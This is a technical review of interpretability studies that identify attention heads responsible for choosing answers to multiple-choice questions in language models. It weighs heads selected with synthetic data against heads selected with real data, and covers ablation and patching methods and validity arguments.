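The researchers then tested five of the best heads on two other datasets. PARARULE Plus has simple sentences about people, for example that Harry is strong and that strong people are smart. Extended-Multi-LogiEval has yes-or-no questions about everyday situations. The researchers built it by having GPT-4o write more items for an existing benchmark. Both are closer to ordinary language than ProntoQA-OOD, but neither is a real dataset in the sense that MMLU is. The table averages the published accuracies over difficulty levels.

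| Head of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | PARARULE Plus | Extended-Multi-LogiEval |
|---|---|---|
| (22,26) | 64.5 | 52.2 |
| (22,16) | 29.4 | 50.7 |
| (21,12) | 48.4 | 64.1 |
| (22,24) | 64.2 | 59.3 |
| (25,22) | 59.9 | 49.9 |
| Model's own answers | 48.6 | 50.1 |

The paper singles out head (22,26) as one that works across datasets, but its lead over the model on Extended-Multi-LogiEval is small. The lead ranges from 0.6 to 3.9 points across difficulty levels, and each level has only 700 to 1,300 questions. Head (22,24) is the better example because it has a clear lead on both datasets.

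Head (22,16) fails in a way that the multiple-choice tests could easily hide. It was right only 29% of the time on PARARULE Plus, where each question has two possible answers, so reversing its answers would make it right 71% of the time, the highest accuracy of any head in the table on that dataset. The head apparently does distinguish true statements from false ones there, but it usually picks the wrong word. Without some labelled questions from the new dataset, nobody could know that its answers needed reversing. In the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, head (22,9) averaged 76% on PARARULE Plus and 39% on Extended-Multi-LogiEval, so a head can also be useful on one dataset and misleading on another.

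### Expert-written questions as the source

An appendix to the logic study includes the comparison that is missing for SSD. Tulchinskii and colleagues chose the top five heads on ProntoQA-OOD, on FOLIO (a set of logic questions written by experts), or on a mixture of the two, and tested each head alone on PARARULE Plus.

The five heads from ProntoQA-OOD average 49% across the levels of difficulty, barely above the model, while those from FOLIO average 59%. Every FOLIO head beats the model at every level, but only two of the ProntoQA-OOD heads do. The result is more striking because PARARULE Plus, with its short sentences and fixed patterns, looks more like ProntoQA-OOD than FOLIO.

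The paper says instead that the mixture gives the best heads on average, but in its own figures the mixture's heads have an average accuracy of only 49%. Two of the five, (22,16) and (24,11), are wrong more often than right. Reversing the answers of heads that score well below half would raise the mixture to about 62% and ProntoQA-OOD to 57%, and leave FOLIO at 59%. So the paper's claim could be right about how much information the heads contain, but not about their accuracy.

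This is a better test of synthetic selection than the one with SSD, and its result is less favourable. The test is small, with five heads per source, one model and one target dataset. Much of the difference comes from one head whose answers are reversed.

### Retrieval heads chosen with real queries

Work on long documents separates another pair of causes, the data used to choose heads and the score used to rank them. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) found its heads with a needle-in-a-haystack test, in which the model must answer a question using a sentence (the needle) hidden in a long irrelevant text. The score counts how often a head attends to the token that the model is about to write, as in the work of Zhao and colleagues.

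*Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* changed both the score and the data. Its QRscore adds up the attention that flows from the question to the relevant documents:

$$\text{QRscore}_h = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{d \in D^*}\sum_{t \in q}\sum_{u \in d} a^{(h)}_{t,u}$$

Here |*q*| is the number of tokens in the question, *D*\* is the set of relevant documents, and *a* is head *h*'s attention weight from question token *t* to document token *u*. The researcher needs to know which documents are relevant but not what the answer is.

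The paper used only 128 examples from Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries, and 70 from LongMemEval, which asks about long chat histories. It then ranked passages by how much attention they received from the 16 best heads. It tested this ranking on BEIR, a collection of search tasks scored from 0 to 100 by how high the relevant passages rank, and on LongMemEval, scored by recall, the percentage of relevant passages found.

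| Score | Data for choosing heads | Llama-3.1-8B, BEIR | Llama-3.1-8B, LongMemEval | Qwen-2.5-7B, BEIR | Qwen-2.5-7B, LongMemEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Needle test | 43.4 | 81.5 | 27.4 | 70.7 |
| QRscore | Needle test | 46.8 | 83.4 | 30.9 | 79.7 |
| QRscore | Natural Questions | 47.5 | 83.9 | 31.9 | 80.2 |
| QRscore | LongMemEval | 47.1 | 85.6 | 32.1 | 83.2 |

For Llama on BEIR, changing only the score used to choose heads adds 3.4 points, and then replacing needle questions with Natural Questions adds another 0.7, so the new score accounts for more than 80% of the improvement. Sixteen random heads scored 37.5, and using the new score with needle questions gives 93% of the improvement from random heads to the best result. There is no result for the old copying score on real data, so real data might matter more with that score.

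The LongMemEval columns suggest that data from the task itself helps more than real data in general. Natural Questions, a real dataset, adds only half a point over the needle test in both models, while examples from LongMemEval add 2.2 points for Llama and 3.5 for Qwen. The needle test also differs from SSD in using ordinary sentences rather than random words, so these results don't show that a better score would fix SSD.

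Counting the heads that two lists share can be misleading. Only eight of the top 32 query-focused heads in Llama are also among the top 32 copying heads, but this can't be attributed to the synthetic data alone, because the score changed too and had the larger effect on BEIR. Three separate samples of 128 Natural Questions produced top-64 lists that shared only 51 to 53 heads, yet BEIR results varied by just 0.2 points.

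Researchers in 2026 use both approaches. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) detects retrieval heads by their copying score on needle tests. *DySCO* (2026) uses query-focused heads instead. *Query-focused and Memory-aware Reranker for Long Context Processing* (2026) uses 1,000 questions from NarrativeQA, a real reading comprehension dataset, to choose 16 query-focused heads in a Qwen3 model.

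Even when heads are chosen on real questions with the new score, they can lose some of their benefit on longer texts. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads* also chose heads on texts of 32,000 tokens and used them on texts of 128,000. On two of the BEIR tasks, Llama scored 56.5 with all its heads, 63.9 with heads chosen on the shorter texts and 67.2 with heads chosen on the longer ones. The heads chosen on shorter texts recovered 69% of the gain, not much more than the 61% that SSD recovered on MMLU. On LongMemEval they recovered 95%.

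## Evidence from removing or replacing heads

A high QK-score shows that an outside observer can read the right answer from a head. To learn whether the model uses that head, researchers have to change the head's output and see whether the model's answer changes.

An answer can be easy to read from a model's vector at one token even though changing it there has almost no effect on the output. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* shows this in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict from the model's vector at a single token which of four options was right. At the line break after the last option, the probe was highly accurate in the middle layers. But when the researchers replaced the part of that vector the probe used with the same part from a prompt with a different answer, the output hardly changed. The same replacement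 at the opening bracket just before the answer letter changed the output completely.

Removing a head with a high QK-score would also change nothing if the head gave most of its attention to tokens outside the options, or if later layers didn't use what it copied.

A head with a poor QK-score can also be essential, and a list of the best heads by QK-score would omit it. For example, an early head may help to mark an option as correct without choosing among the options at the end of the prompt, and a later head may only turn a chosen position into a letter.

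### Setting select-and-copy heads to zero

In the 2024 version of their paper, Tulchinskii and colleagues ranked the heads of LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-3-8B by how often their attention weights favoured the right option. They then set the outputs of the ten best heads to zero and measured the model's accuracy. When they ranked the heads by attention to the line breaks, accuracy fell sharply on most datasets, sometimes to below chance. For comparison, they removed ten random heads in each of five runs, all from layers 12 to 20, where the best heads are.

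The revised version uses LLaMA-3.1-8B and a different group of heads, those with a QK-score accuracy above chance. Setting these heads to zero reduced the model's accuracy to near chance. The control was again five runs with an equal number of random heads, but the paper doesn't mention restricting them to the middle layers.

That restriction makes the control stricter. Layers 12 to 20 of LLaMA-2-7B contain 288 of its 1,024 heads, so ten heads drawn from the whole model would include fewer than three from those layers on average. If the model relies mostly on its middle layers to answer multiple-choice questions, removing any ten heads there might do more damage than removing ten from the whole model. The select-and-copy heads would then seem special only because they are in those layers. The 2024 control rules this out, which makes the older experiment better evidence that these particular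 heads matter.

An even stricter control would remove middle-layer heads that attend to the ends of the options but usually favour a wrong one. If this did just as much damage, the model would depend on heads that attend to the options, whether or not they usually favour the correct one.

Five random runs are also a small sample. If the chosen heads were no different from random ones, removing or replacing them would still do more damage than all five random runs one time in six. A very large gap can still be convincing if the random runs give similar results to one another. A small gap needs many more runs, which take little effort because the researchers only have to run the model again.

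### Tuned models and the cut-off for "above chance"

The results are weaker for two models with further training, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Removing the select-and-copy heads still lowered accuracy substantially, but in some cases removing random heads lowered it by a comparable amount. Tulchinskii and colleagues suggest that other heads, associated with in-context learning or alignment, may contribute to the decision in these models.

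This may be right, but the method could also explain the result. If removing random heads did about as much damage, random removal must have been quite harmful, which suggests that the groups were large. A large random group drawn from the whole model is likely to include heads in the first few layers, which all later layers depend on. Both removals would then break the model. It would be more informative to compare removing the ten best heads with removing ten random middle-layer heads, as in the 2024 version.

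The cut-off is also a problem because a head can beat chance without responding to the content of the options. If the cut-off was the 16.7% expected from guessing, it would have included heads that always choose A. Every head in the first layer of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B does this, so setting these heads to zero would have switched off attention in that entire layer, and no language model would be expected to work normally after that. A cut-off based on permutation accuracy would exclude such heads.

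A fall to chance can also have several causes. The model may no longer be able to identify the right option, it may identify the option but fail to produce its letter, or it may have lost the ability to process text in general. Checking how well the damaged model predicts ordinary text would test for the general loss. To separate the first two causes, a researcher could ask for the answer's text instead of its letter.

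Accuracy must also start high enough for a drop to be visible. Without worked examples, LLaMA-2-7B scored only 26.5% on HellaSwag and 21.1% on HaluDialogue before any heads were removed. For such a model, the difference between the right letter's score and the other letters' scores is a better measure, because it can fall even when the model's choice was already wrong.

### Zero, an average or another answer

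Zero ablation sets a head's output to zero, which removes everything the head contributes, including parts unrelated to the question. Suppose one number in the output is 5.2 when the correct option is A and 4.8 when it is B. The number indicates the answer by deviating 0.2 from an average of 5. Average ablation replaces both values with 5, which removes the information about the answer and leaves the rest. Zero ablation changes the number by about 5, or 25 times the deviation. Later layers may never have received a value near zero during training, and they could fail for that reason alone.

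The effect of replacing a head's output with an average also depends on which text the average is taken over. An average over multiple-choice questions keeps whatever the head does on all of them, such as indicating that the model should answer with a letter. An average over ordinary text would remove this as well, so it would usually reduce performance more.

A third method, resampling ablation, replaces a head's output with its output on another prompt. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) used it with pairs of questions that had different right answers. This keeps the values realistic but inserts evidence for a wrong answer. If ten heads each add one point to the score of answer A, setting five of them to zero leaves A five points ahead of answer B, while replacing those five with outputs that each add a point to B leaves a tie. The same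 heads can therefore look much more important under resampling than under zero ablation.

Lieberum and colleagues also point out that setting a component in the last few layers to zero can change the influence of every other component. This is because the model rescales its final vector to a standard size before converting it into scores for the possible next tokens, and the last few layers supply most of the vector's size before rescaling.

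Removing heads can also understate their importance, because other heads may compensate. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Removing all the heads they had identified as copying "Mary" to the end of the sentence reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one by only about 5%, because other heads compensated. A researcher who looked only at the final answer could have wrongly concluded that the removed heads didn't matter in the intact model.

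Testing select-and-copy heads one at a time is risky because other heads can compensate for the one removed. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, heads (17,24) and (17,26) use the same keys and both do well on the real datasets. If one were removed, the other could probably still find the right option. Removing all four heads that share a set of keys would reduce this problem, but heads in other layers could still compensate.

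### Correct letter heads in Chinchilla

Lieberum and colleagues ran one of the earliest intervention studies of multiple-choice heads, which included a synthetic test very similar to SSD. They worked at Google DeepMind and studied its Chinchilla model, which has 70 billion parameters and 5,120 heads and is not publicly available. Given five worked examples, Chinchilla chose the right letter on 68% of MMLU questions, while versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters performed at about chance.

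The researchers first calculated each component's direct effect on the score of the right letter. Forty-five components, made up of 32 attention heads and 13 multi-layer perceptrons, accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. The researchers then ran the model on one question but replaced the outputs of all 45 components with their outputs from another question that had a different answer. The model gave the second question's answer most of the time, so these components were enough to carry the answer to the output.

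The inserted outputs already reflected the work of earlier layers, so the researchers found only the last part of the process, which was what they set out to study. They also used only six MMLU topics on which Chinchilla did especially well.

One group of the 32 heads, the "correct letter heads", attends from the end of the prompt to the label of the right option and raises the score of that letter. Tulchinskii and colleagues' heads attend instead to the end of the option's text. Because a label comes before its text, correct letter heads probably need information about which option is right before they can find its label.

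The correct letter heads seem to get this information from "content gatherers", heads that attend from the end of the prompt to the text of the right option. The most prominent content gatherer is head 18 in layer 24, which acts mainly by supplying the queries of the correct letter heads. Its total effect on the answer, including effects through later components, was much larger than its direct effect, so a search by direct effect alone would greatly underestimate it. By the definitions in the two papers, content gatherers match select-and-copy heads more closely than correct letter heads do.

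Direct effects can also overestimate a head's importance. Lieberum and colleagues found that the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. They had no satisfying explanation, but suggested that later parts of the model may weaken scores that are too strong. They also suspected that compensation had distorted some of their single-component results.

### An unpublished match

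The synthetic test, in an appendix, uses questions that read "Which of the following options corresponds to", followed by a word or a piece of a word. Tulchinskii and colleagues later used the same wording for SSD. In the printed example, the item to match is "concent", and the options are "concent", "confir", "rout" and "cand". Only the largest version of Chinchilla did better than chance. The smaller versions had learned to answer with A, B, C or D, but spread their probability evenly over the four.

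According to the appendix, the synthetic questions led to "largely" the same components as MMLU, including the same correct letter heads. The appendix does not show the data. Without the two lists of components, readers cannot calculate the overlap or check which heads appear in only one.

If "largely" means more than half, the overlap is far greater than chance would produce, since two random lists of 32 heads from a pool of 5,120 would share 0.2 heads on average. But the heads that directly affect the letter do the same task in both tests, because the model has to output A, B, C or D either way. One would therefore expect them to match even if the model identified the right option in completely different ways. The appendix names correct letter heads and "amplification heads", which seem to strengthen an answer the model has already found, but it doesn't mention content gatherers. A match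 among content gatherers would be the most informative, because they act closer to the point where the model selects an option.

Further tests with changed labels showed the limits of the explanation of correct letter heads. Lieberum and colleagues reduced the queries and keys of these heads to three dimensions without losing performance on ordinary MMLU questions. When they replaced A to D with random capital letters, patching in the attention patterns from these reduced queries and keys recovered only a third to half of the loss. With numbers as labels, Chinchilla did badly and the heads didn't seem to contribute. The heads appear to track an option's position in the list and to rely partly on the familiar letters. A synthetic test that always uses A to D, as the main version of SSD does, would not reveal this.

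### Layer 24 in Olmo

Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) published patching results for both synthetic and real data in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*. Their synthetic task, Colors, has 105 test questions, such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", with yellow, grey, blue and pink as the options. As in SSD, the question contains the answer, but here the question is an ordinary sentence. For real data, they used 1,000 questions each from HellaSwag and MMLU.

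They studied Olmo 0724 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, mostly with three worked examples in the prompt. They first presented the same question twice with the right option in different positions, for example as A and then as B. In the run where A was right, they replaced the model's vector at the last token with the vector from the other run. They repeated this for each layer and looked for the layer where the model's answer changed from A to B.

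In Olmo, which has 32 layers, that point was layer 24 on both Colors and HellaSwag. Layers 22 and 23 also had a small effect on HellaSwag. Patching the attention and multi-layer perceptron outputs separately on HellaSwag showed that the effect came from attention, and patching individual heads traced the effect in layer 24 to a single head.

The paper reports head-level patching only for HellaSwag, so the results for the two datasets point to the same layer but not necessarily the same head. That layer has 32 heads. The head that carries the answer on HellaSwag may also carry it on Colors, but another head in that layer could produce the same layer-level result. Repeating the head-level test on Colors would settle this and require only 32 patches per question.

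| | Colors | HellaSwag | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching whole layers in Olmo | Layer 24 | Layer 24, with small effects from 22 and 23 | The same layer matters |
| Patching single heads in Olmo | Not reported | One head in layer 24 | No comparison of heads |

The agreement on the layer is also less surprising because the researchers used only questions that the model answered correctly in both versions. This is a reasonable condition for patching, but it excludes the HellaSwag questions that the model answered incorrectly in either version. On the remaining questions, the model identifies the right option and then moves that information to the last token. Patching finds where this move happens, but it can't show whether the model identified the option by a repeated word on Colors and by its meaning on HellaSwag.

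For Llama and Qwen, the comparison across all three datasets relies on a different method. Wiegreffe and colleagues converted the vector after each layer into scores for the answer letters, to see where the right letter started to stand out. The pattern was similar across datasets within each model, though the important layers differed between models. In Olmo, layers 26 and 29 increased the right letter's score the most. The method misses information the model has not yet converted into a letter, which is probably why it doesn't single out layer 24.

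They also applied this method to the outputs of individual heads on HellaSwag. In each layer of Olmo, only one to four of the 32 heads noticeably affected the score of any answer letter, and some affected one letter more than another. The multi-layer perceptrons raised the scores of all the letters about equally, so most of the difference between the scores of right and wrong letters came from attention.

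When Wiegreffe and colleagues patched between a prompt with labels A to D and a prompt with other letters or numbers, keeping the correct option in the same place, the new label appeared only from layer 29. They suggest in a footnote that layer 24 may carry the position of the correct option and layer 29 the label at that position. With unusual labels such as Q, Z, R and X, Olmo gave some probability to A, B, C and D in earlier layers, although none of them was in the prompt.

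### Deciding on an option and binding it to a letter

*When Models Decide and When They Bind* examines the same division between choosing an option and finding its label, and calls the second step binding. It uses 2,365 science questions from ARC-Easy and a version of Colors in which "this object" replaces the object's name. A model can answer the original question about corn from memory, but not "This object is white. What color is this object?"

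The researchers trained probes on ARC-Easy to identify which of the four options was right, then shuffled the labels without moving the options. At the line break after the last option, probes in the middle layers could still identify the position of the right option but not its new label. Close to the answer, probes could identify the new label but not the position. This suggests that the models select an option soon after processing the list, and find its label only when they are about to answer.

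They also trained a probe to judge each option separately, using the model's vector at the line break after the option, the token whose key the QK-score usually uses. A probe trained on ARC-Easy identified the right option in every question of the colour task, in layers 12 to 27 of the Llama model and 20 to 35 of the Qwen model. The vectors for an option that answers a science question therefore have something in common with the vectors for an option that repeats a colour.

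But the probe was trained on real questions and tested on synthetic ones, which is the easier direction. A probe that detected only whether an option was related to the question could also score 100% on the colour task, because the wrong colours don't appear in the question. Training the probe on colours and testing it on ARC-Easy would show whether the synthetic task is enough to find the signal that matters on real questions.

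### Moving the signal for correctness

To test whether the model uses this signal, the researchers made altered prompts by swapping either the labels or the contents of two options. They took vectors from the line breaks of the original ("clean") prompt and inserted them into the altered ("corrupted") one. They inserted either the entire vector or only the single number that the probe reads. Their measure, faithfulness, is how much of the original answer this restores:

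$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{corrupt}}}{\ell_{\text{clean}} - \ell_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

Here ℓ is the score the model gives to the original prompt's answer letter. A faithfulness of 0 means patching had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the letter's score.

| What the researchers inserted | Llama, labels swapped | Llama, contents swapped | Qwen, labels swapped | Qwen, contents swapped |
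|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe's number, at the option with the same content | −0.01 | −0.28 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Probe's number, at the option with the same label | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Entire vector, at the option with the same content | 1.02 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Entire vector, at the option with the same label | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

A signal that meant only "this option is right", with no connection to any label, would produce exactly the pattern in the first two rows. This explanation is simpler than the paper's, which is that the signal is tied to an option's label. Suppose the object is white and the original options include "(A) white" and "(B) grey", which become "(B) white" and "(A) grey" after the labels are swapped. Copying the signal from "white" in the original prompt to "white" in the altered one replaces a high correctness score with another high one, so nothing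 should change. Copying it to the option labelled A marks "grey" as correct, so the model should answer A, as it did originally.

Either way, the second row is important evidence about heads that read the ends of options. Changing one number per option moved the Llama model most of the way to a different answer, and the Qwen model a little under halfway. An outside observer can read the signal at the line breaks, and this result shows that later parts of the model use it too. Attention heads must be involved, since only attention can carry information from a line break to the end of the prompt.

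The experiment does not identify those heads because the researchers patched the vectors that all heads read from. They leave the study of individual heads to future work. A follow-up could insert the correctness signal at a wrong option and test which heads shift their attention to it. Removing those heads should then prevent the answer from changing. If the same heads also ranked highly by QK-score, this would connect the score to a cause of the answer.

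The synthetic tests Colors and SSD exercise the binding stage almost completely, because the model has to match its chosen option to a label and output that label, just as it does on MMLU. They exercise the deciding stage only in a very simple form, because one option repeats a word from the question. Intervention studies that look for effects on the answer letter, near the end of the prompt, should therefore find much the same heads with synthetic and real data. This overlap is much less certain for the heads that help the model judge the options.

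MIB, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), also includes both a colour-copying task and ARC questions. It scores how well each method finds the important parts of a model separately for each model and task, so high scores on both tasks don't show that the tasks depend on the same heads. According to *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, the benchmark's analysis suggests that models first work out the position of the right option and then use that position to look up the label. This agrees with the results from Chinchilla and Olmo.

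### When a synthetic score finds less important heads

Research on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, shows how a synthetic score can mislead. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Yin and Steinhardt compared two kinds of heads in 12 language models. They identified induction heads using a synthetic test that repeats a sequence of random tokens. They identified "function vector heads", whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task, by measuring how those outputs affect the model's answers.

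Researchers ablated induction heads and function vector heads separately and found that performance with worked examples depended mainly on the function vector heads, especially in larger models. Some heads belonged to both groups. When these were left in place, removing the other induction heads did little damage. Much of the apparent importance of induction heads therefore came from those that were also function vector heads.

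This closely parallels the worry about SSD that a head may score well because it detects repetition, while the model relies on other heads for real questions. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of synthetic data, because the ways of scoring heads differed too. The researchers chose the function vector heads by their effect on answers, so removing them should affect answers more. The researchers also found that many function vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training, so a synthetic score can identify a head by something it no longer mainly does.

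An earlier study, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023), shows that even a large overlap between the heads that matter for two tasks can hide a difference in behaviour. It compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In one, the model has to complete a sentence with the right name. In the other, it reads a list of objects and their colours and has to give the colour of one of them. About 78% of the heads that mattered were the same for both tasks.

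The model still got only 49.6% of the colour questions right. Some heads that suppress the wrong name in the first task were not suppressing the wrong colours in the second. When the researchers adjusted four heads in the middle layers to suppress the wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. Both tasks use artificial templates, so this result does not compare synthetic data with real data. But it shows why researchers who list the heads shared between tasks should also check what each head does in each task.

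### Removing heads from each list

The two published lists for LLaMA-3.1-8B would allow a direct test of SSD. Twenty-five heads are only on the SSD list, 12 are only on the real-set list, and five are on both. A researcher could remove 12 of the SSD-only heads and measure the loss on SSD and on MMLU, then do the same with the 12 real-set-only heads. Random groups with the same number of heads in each layer would serve as controls.

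If the SSD-only heads mainly detect repeated words, removing them should reduce the right letter's lead much more on SSD than on MMLU. If they select options in general, the lead should fall on both. Removing the five shared heads, and other sets of five heads as controls, would test whether being on both lists is a better sign of importance than being on one. Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test on retrieval heads by patching shared and unshared groups, and the shared heads were not always the better choice.

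Accuracy would be a poor measure because, when a model is near 100% on SSD, the correct answer could lose much of its lead without the model making more mistakes. Other heads could also compensate for the removed ones and hide the loss. Removing heads in larger and larger groups would help with both problems, since the lead should eventually collapse if no other heads can do the same job.

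## What agreement and disagreement between the sources show

Head (17,26) of LLaMA-3.1-8B is one of the 30 best heads on English SSD and is in the top 5% on all four real datasets. One might reason about it as follows:

1. The head scores high on both SSD and real questions.
2. The two sources have nothing else in common that would give a head high scores on both.
3. So the head selects options by their content.

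The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a head could succeed on each source for a different wrong reason. For example, it might respond to the repeated word on SSD and to the best-written ending on HellaSwag. Few heads should do both, so this problem is small. The claim that the sources have nothing else in common is a bigger problem.

The claim about high scores is fairly safe for LLaMA-3.1-8B, but a high score means getting nearly every item right on SSD and only doing better than most other heads on the real datasets. The best head of LLaMA-2-7B was right on only about a third of MMLU questions. It clearly has some information about the answers, but calling it a mechanism for selecting the right option is a stretch, because it usually selects a wrong one.

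### What the two sources have in common

Tulchinskii and colleagues used the same layout for SSD and the real questions, and read each head's choice the same way, from the QK-score at the line break. Some of these shared features are harmless. A preference for one letter, for example, can't produce a high score on either source.

Association between words is harder to rule out. One of the printed MMLU questions asks whether the Louvre is in Paris, Lyon, Geneva or Vichy. A head that chose the option most closely associated with the question would get this right, even if it ignored what the question asked. It would also do well on SSD, since a word is most closely associated with itself.

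A question with "not" in it would show whether a head relies on association. The options in the MMLU question about depression were three neurotransmitters and a drug, thorazine. If the question were "Which of these is not a neurotransmitter?", a head that relied on association would probably choose one of the neurotransmitters.

A head could also score high on both sources by reading a signal that earlier layers have placed on the correct option. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* found such a signal at the line breaks, and changing it often changed the model's answer. The signal also seems to reach later tokens. On the colour task, the vectors at the letter C in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct formed separate groups depending on whether option B was correct, most clearly in the middle layers.

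A head that reads such a mark selects the right option, and its choice depends indirectly on the option's content. But other components earlier in the network have already compared the options with the question, so anyone who wants to find where the model evaluates the options would have to look there.

Results from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B suggest that many heads work this way. On a question the model answered correctly, 22 of the 28 heads in a layer about four fifths of the way through the network favoured the right option. Most of them were probably using a result computed in earlier layers rather than each evaluating the options separately.

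### How shared errors change the numbers

Suppose that 20 of a model's 1,024 heads select options by content, and that each test flags 90% of these heads and 5% of the others. One test alone would flag 18 of the 20 heads and about 50 others, so only about 26% of the flagged heads would select options by content.

A second test helps if it makes different mistakes. Let *r* be the proportion of the first test's false heads that the second test also flags. If the two tests miss genuine heads independently, the proportion of genuine heads among those that pass both is

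$$\frac{20 \times 0.9^2}{20 \times 0.9^2 + 1{,}004 \times 0.05 \times r}$$

| Proportion of false heads flagged again (*r*) | Heads that pass both tests | Genuine heads among them |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent errors) | 19 | 87% |
| 20% | 26 | 62% |
| 50% | 41 | 39% |
| 100% (identical errors) | 66 | 24% |

Agreement between the tests is strong evidence that a head matters if their errors are independent. If both tests wrongly pass the same heads, requiring agreement is slightly worse than using one test, because the second test removes a few genuine heads and none of the false ones. Once *r* passes about a third, most of the heads that pass both tests are false positives.

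The size of the overlap does not reveal this. Two random lists of 68 heads would share four or five, so the overlap in every row of the table is far above chance. The overlap is also largest when the errors are identical, so a researcher who treated a larger overlap as better evidence would be most confident in the worst case.

Adding more tests with the same weakness doesn't help either. If a third test flagged the same false heads, the proportion of genuine heads would fall from 24% to 23%. If its errors were independent of the other tests' errors, the proportion would rise to 85%. One test in a different format could therefore be more useful than several more benchmarks, or translations of SSD, in the same layout.

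Nobody has measured *r* for SSD and the real datasets. It is probably well below 100%, since a head that only detects repeated words shouldn't score well on MMLU. But two measurements of the same model can share many errors. On MMLU, the best head of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was wrong on 30.9% of questions, and the model itself was wrong on 32.8%. If these errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 10% of questions, but both were wrong on 24.9%. This compares answers rather than lists of heads, and difficult questions must explain part of the overlap. The same calculation for pairs of heads would show which heads tend to fail together.

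### Convergent and discriminant validation

Psychologists have a similar problem when they measure a trait such as honesty. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued that a new measure needs evidence that it agrees with other methods of measuring the same trait (convergent validation) and that it doesn't agree too closely with measures of different traits (discriminant validation).

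In one of their examples, a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated their classmates, and the ratings for courtesy and honesty had a correlation of 0.74. But the courtesy ratings had a correlation of only 0.13 with courtesy as measured by a word-association test. The ratings apparently depended much more on the method than on the trait, perhaps because children gave classmates they liked high ratings for everything.

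Campbell and Fiske treat the independence of two methods as a matter of degree. Agreement between very similar methods shows that a measurement is reliable, while agreement between very different methods shows that it is valid. Finding the same heads with two halves of MMLU, or with SSD in English and Italian, is mostly evidence of reliability. SSD and MMLU are less alike, but they still use the same layout, token and score. Comparing the QK-score on SSD with activation patching on questions with written answers would come much closer to testing validity.

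Discriminant validation requires a task on which a head that selects by content should do badly. One could keep SSD's options and layout but ask "Which of the following options is listed third?", and vary the position asked about so that a head can't succeed by always choosing C. Because the words in the options no longer matter, a head that compares their meanings with the question should perform near chance, while one that detects a general signal marking the correct answer should still do well.

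This control task would also give a better standard for judging overlap. Campbell and Fiske advise looking for agreement about a trait beyond what a common method would produce. If the SSD list shared five heads with the real-set list and five with the position-task list, the common layout could explain both overlaps. If it shared five with the real-set list but only one with the position-task list, the larger overlap would be some evidence about content.

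A control of this kind rules out only one alternative. Campbell and Fiske point out that researchers can show that a trait differs from the other traits they have measured, but not from all other traits. It can also be unclear what belongs to the trait and what belongs to the method. Repetition, for example, is a flaw of SSD for someone who studies how models judge options, but it would be the trait itself for someone who studies copying. Marsh and colleagues, in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, find this ambiguity, among other problems, in modern statistical versions of the framework.

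### Heads that score high on both

Tulchinskii and colleagues name four heads of LLaMA-3.1-8B that beat the model's own answers on all the real datasets and rank high on SSD: (16,19), (17,26), (17,29) and (18,9). Two of them, (16,19) and (17,29), are missing from the top 30 on the English version of SSD and appear only in the rankings for other languages, so even which heads belong to this group depends on the version of SSD.

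The main question about these heads is whether they compare the options with the question or read a mark that earlier layers put on the correct option. Putting the options before the question would help to separate these explanations, since earlier layers then couldn't do this. The items with "not" and the decoy items would then test whether the heads rely on association or repetition.

### Heads that score high only on synthetic questions

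Heads (11,24) and (11,25) are on the SSD lists for all four languages but not on the real-set list. They may only detect repeated words. But they could also compare meanings and lack the information they need for the real set, since only 11 layers have processed the text before them. By that point the model may have computed that two words match but not yet which city has the Louvre. Items with a synonym in place of the repeated word would distinguish these explanations, because they require comparing meanings but very little factual knowledge.

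Head (16,27) is more puzzling. It is on all four SSD lists and uses the same keys as (16,26), which is on both the English SSD list and the real-set list. Any difference between their QK-scores must therefore come from their queries. Comparing the two queries on prompts that differ only in the question could show what each responds to. This would be more useful than replacing the query of (16,27) with that of (16,26) on real questions, which would only reproduce the scores of (16,26).

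The difference may also be smaller than it looks. A head had to be in the top 5% on all four real datasets to make the list, so (16,27) could have been left off because it narrowly missed the cutoff on one of them. Its accuracy on each dataset would show whether this happened.

A head can also score low on real questions because the model lacks the relevant information. When Tulchinskii and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on HaluDialogue, the accuracy of its best head rose from 37.1% to 90.5%. Fine-tuning may have changed the heads, and the best head may be a different one afterwards. Still, a head can't select the right option if the rest of the model doesn't supply the information. Testing heads only on facts that the model gets right in free-form answers would reduce this problem.

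### Heads that score high only on real questions

Head (17,24), the most consistent head on the real datasets, may be missing from the SSD lists only because of the ceiling effect. Head (14,5) is also missing from all the SSD lists, but it is in the top 1% only on HellaSwag and HaluDialogue. The task in both datasets is to choose the best continuation of a text. The head might detect whether an option fits what came before, which SSD never requires, or it might respond to well-written text. Scoring the head with the scene or dialogue removed would distinguish between these two explanations.

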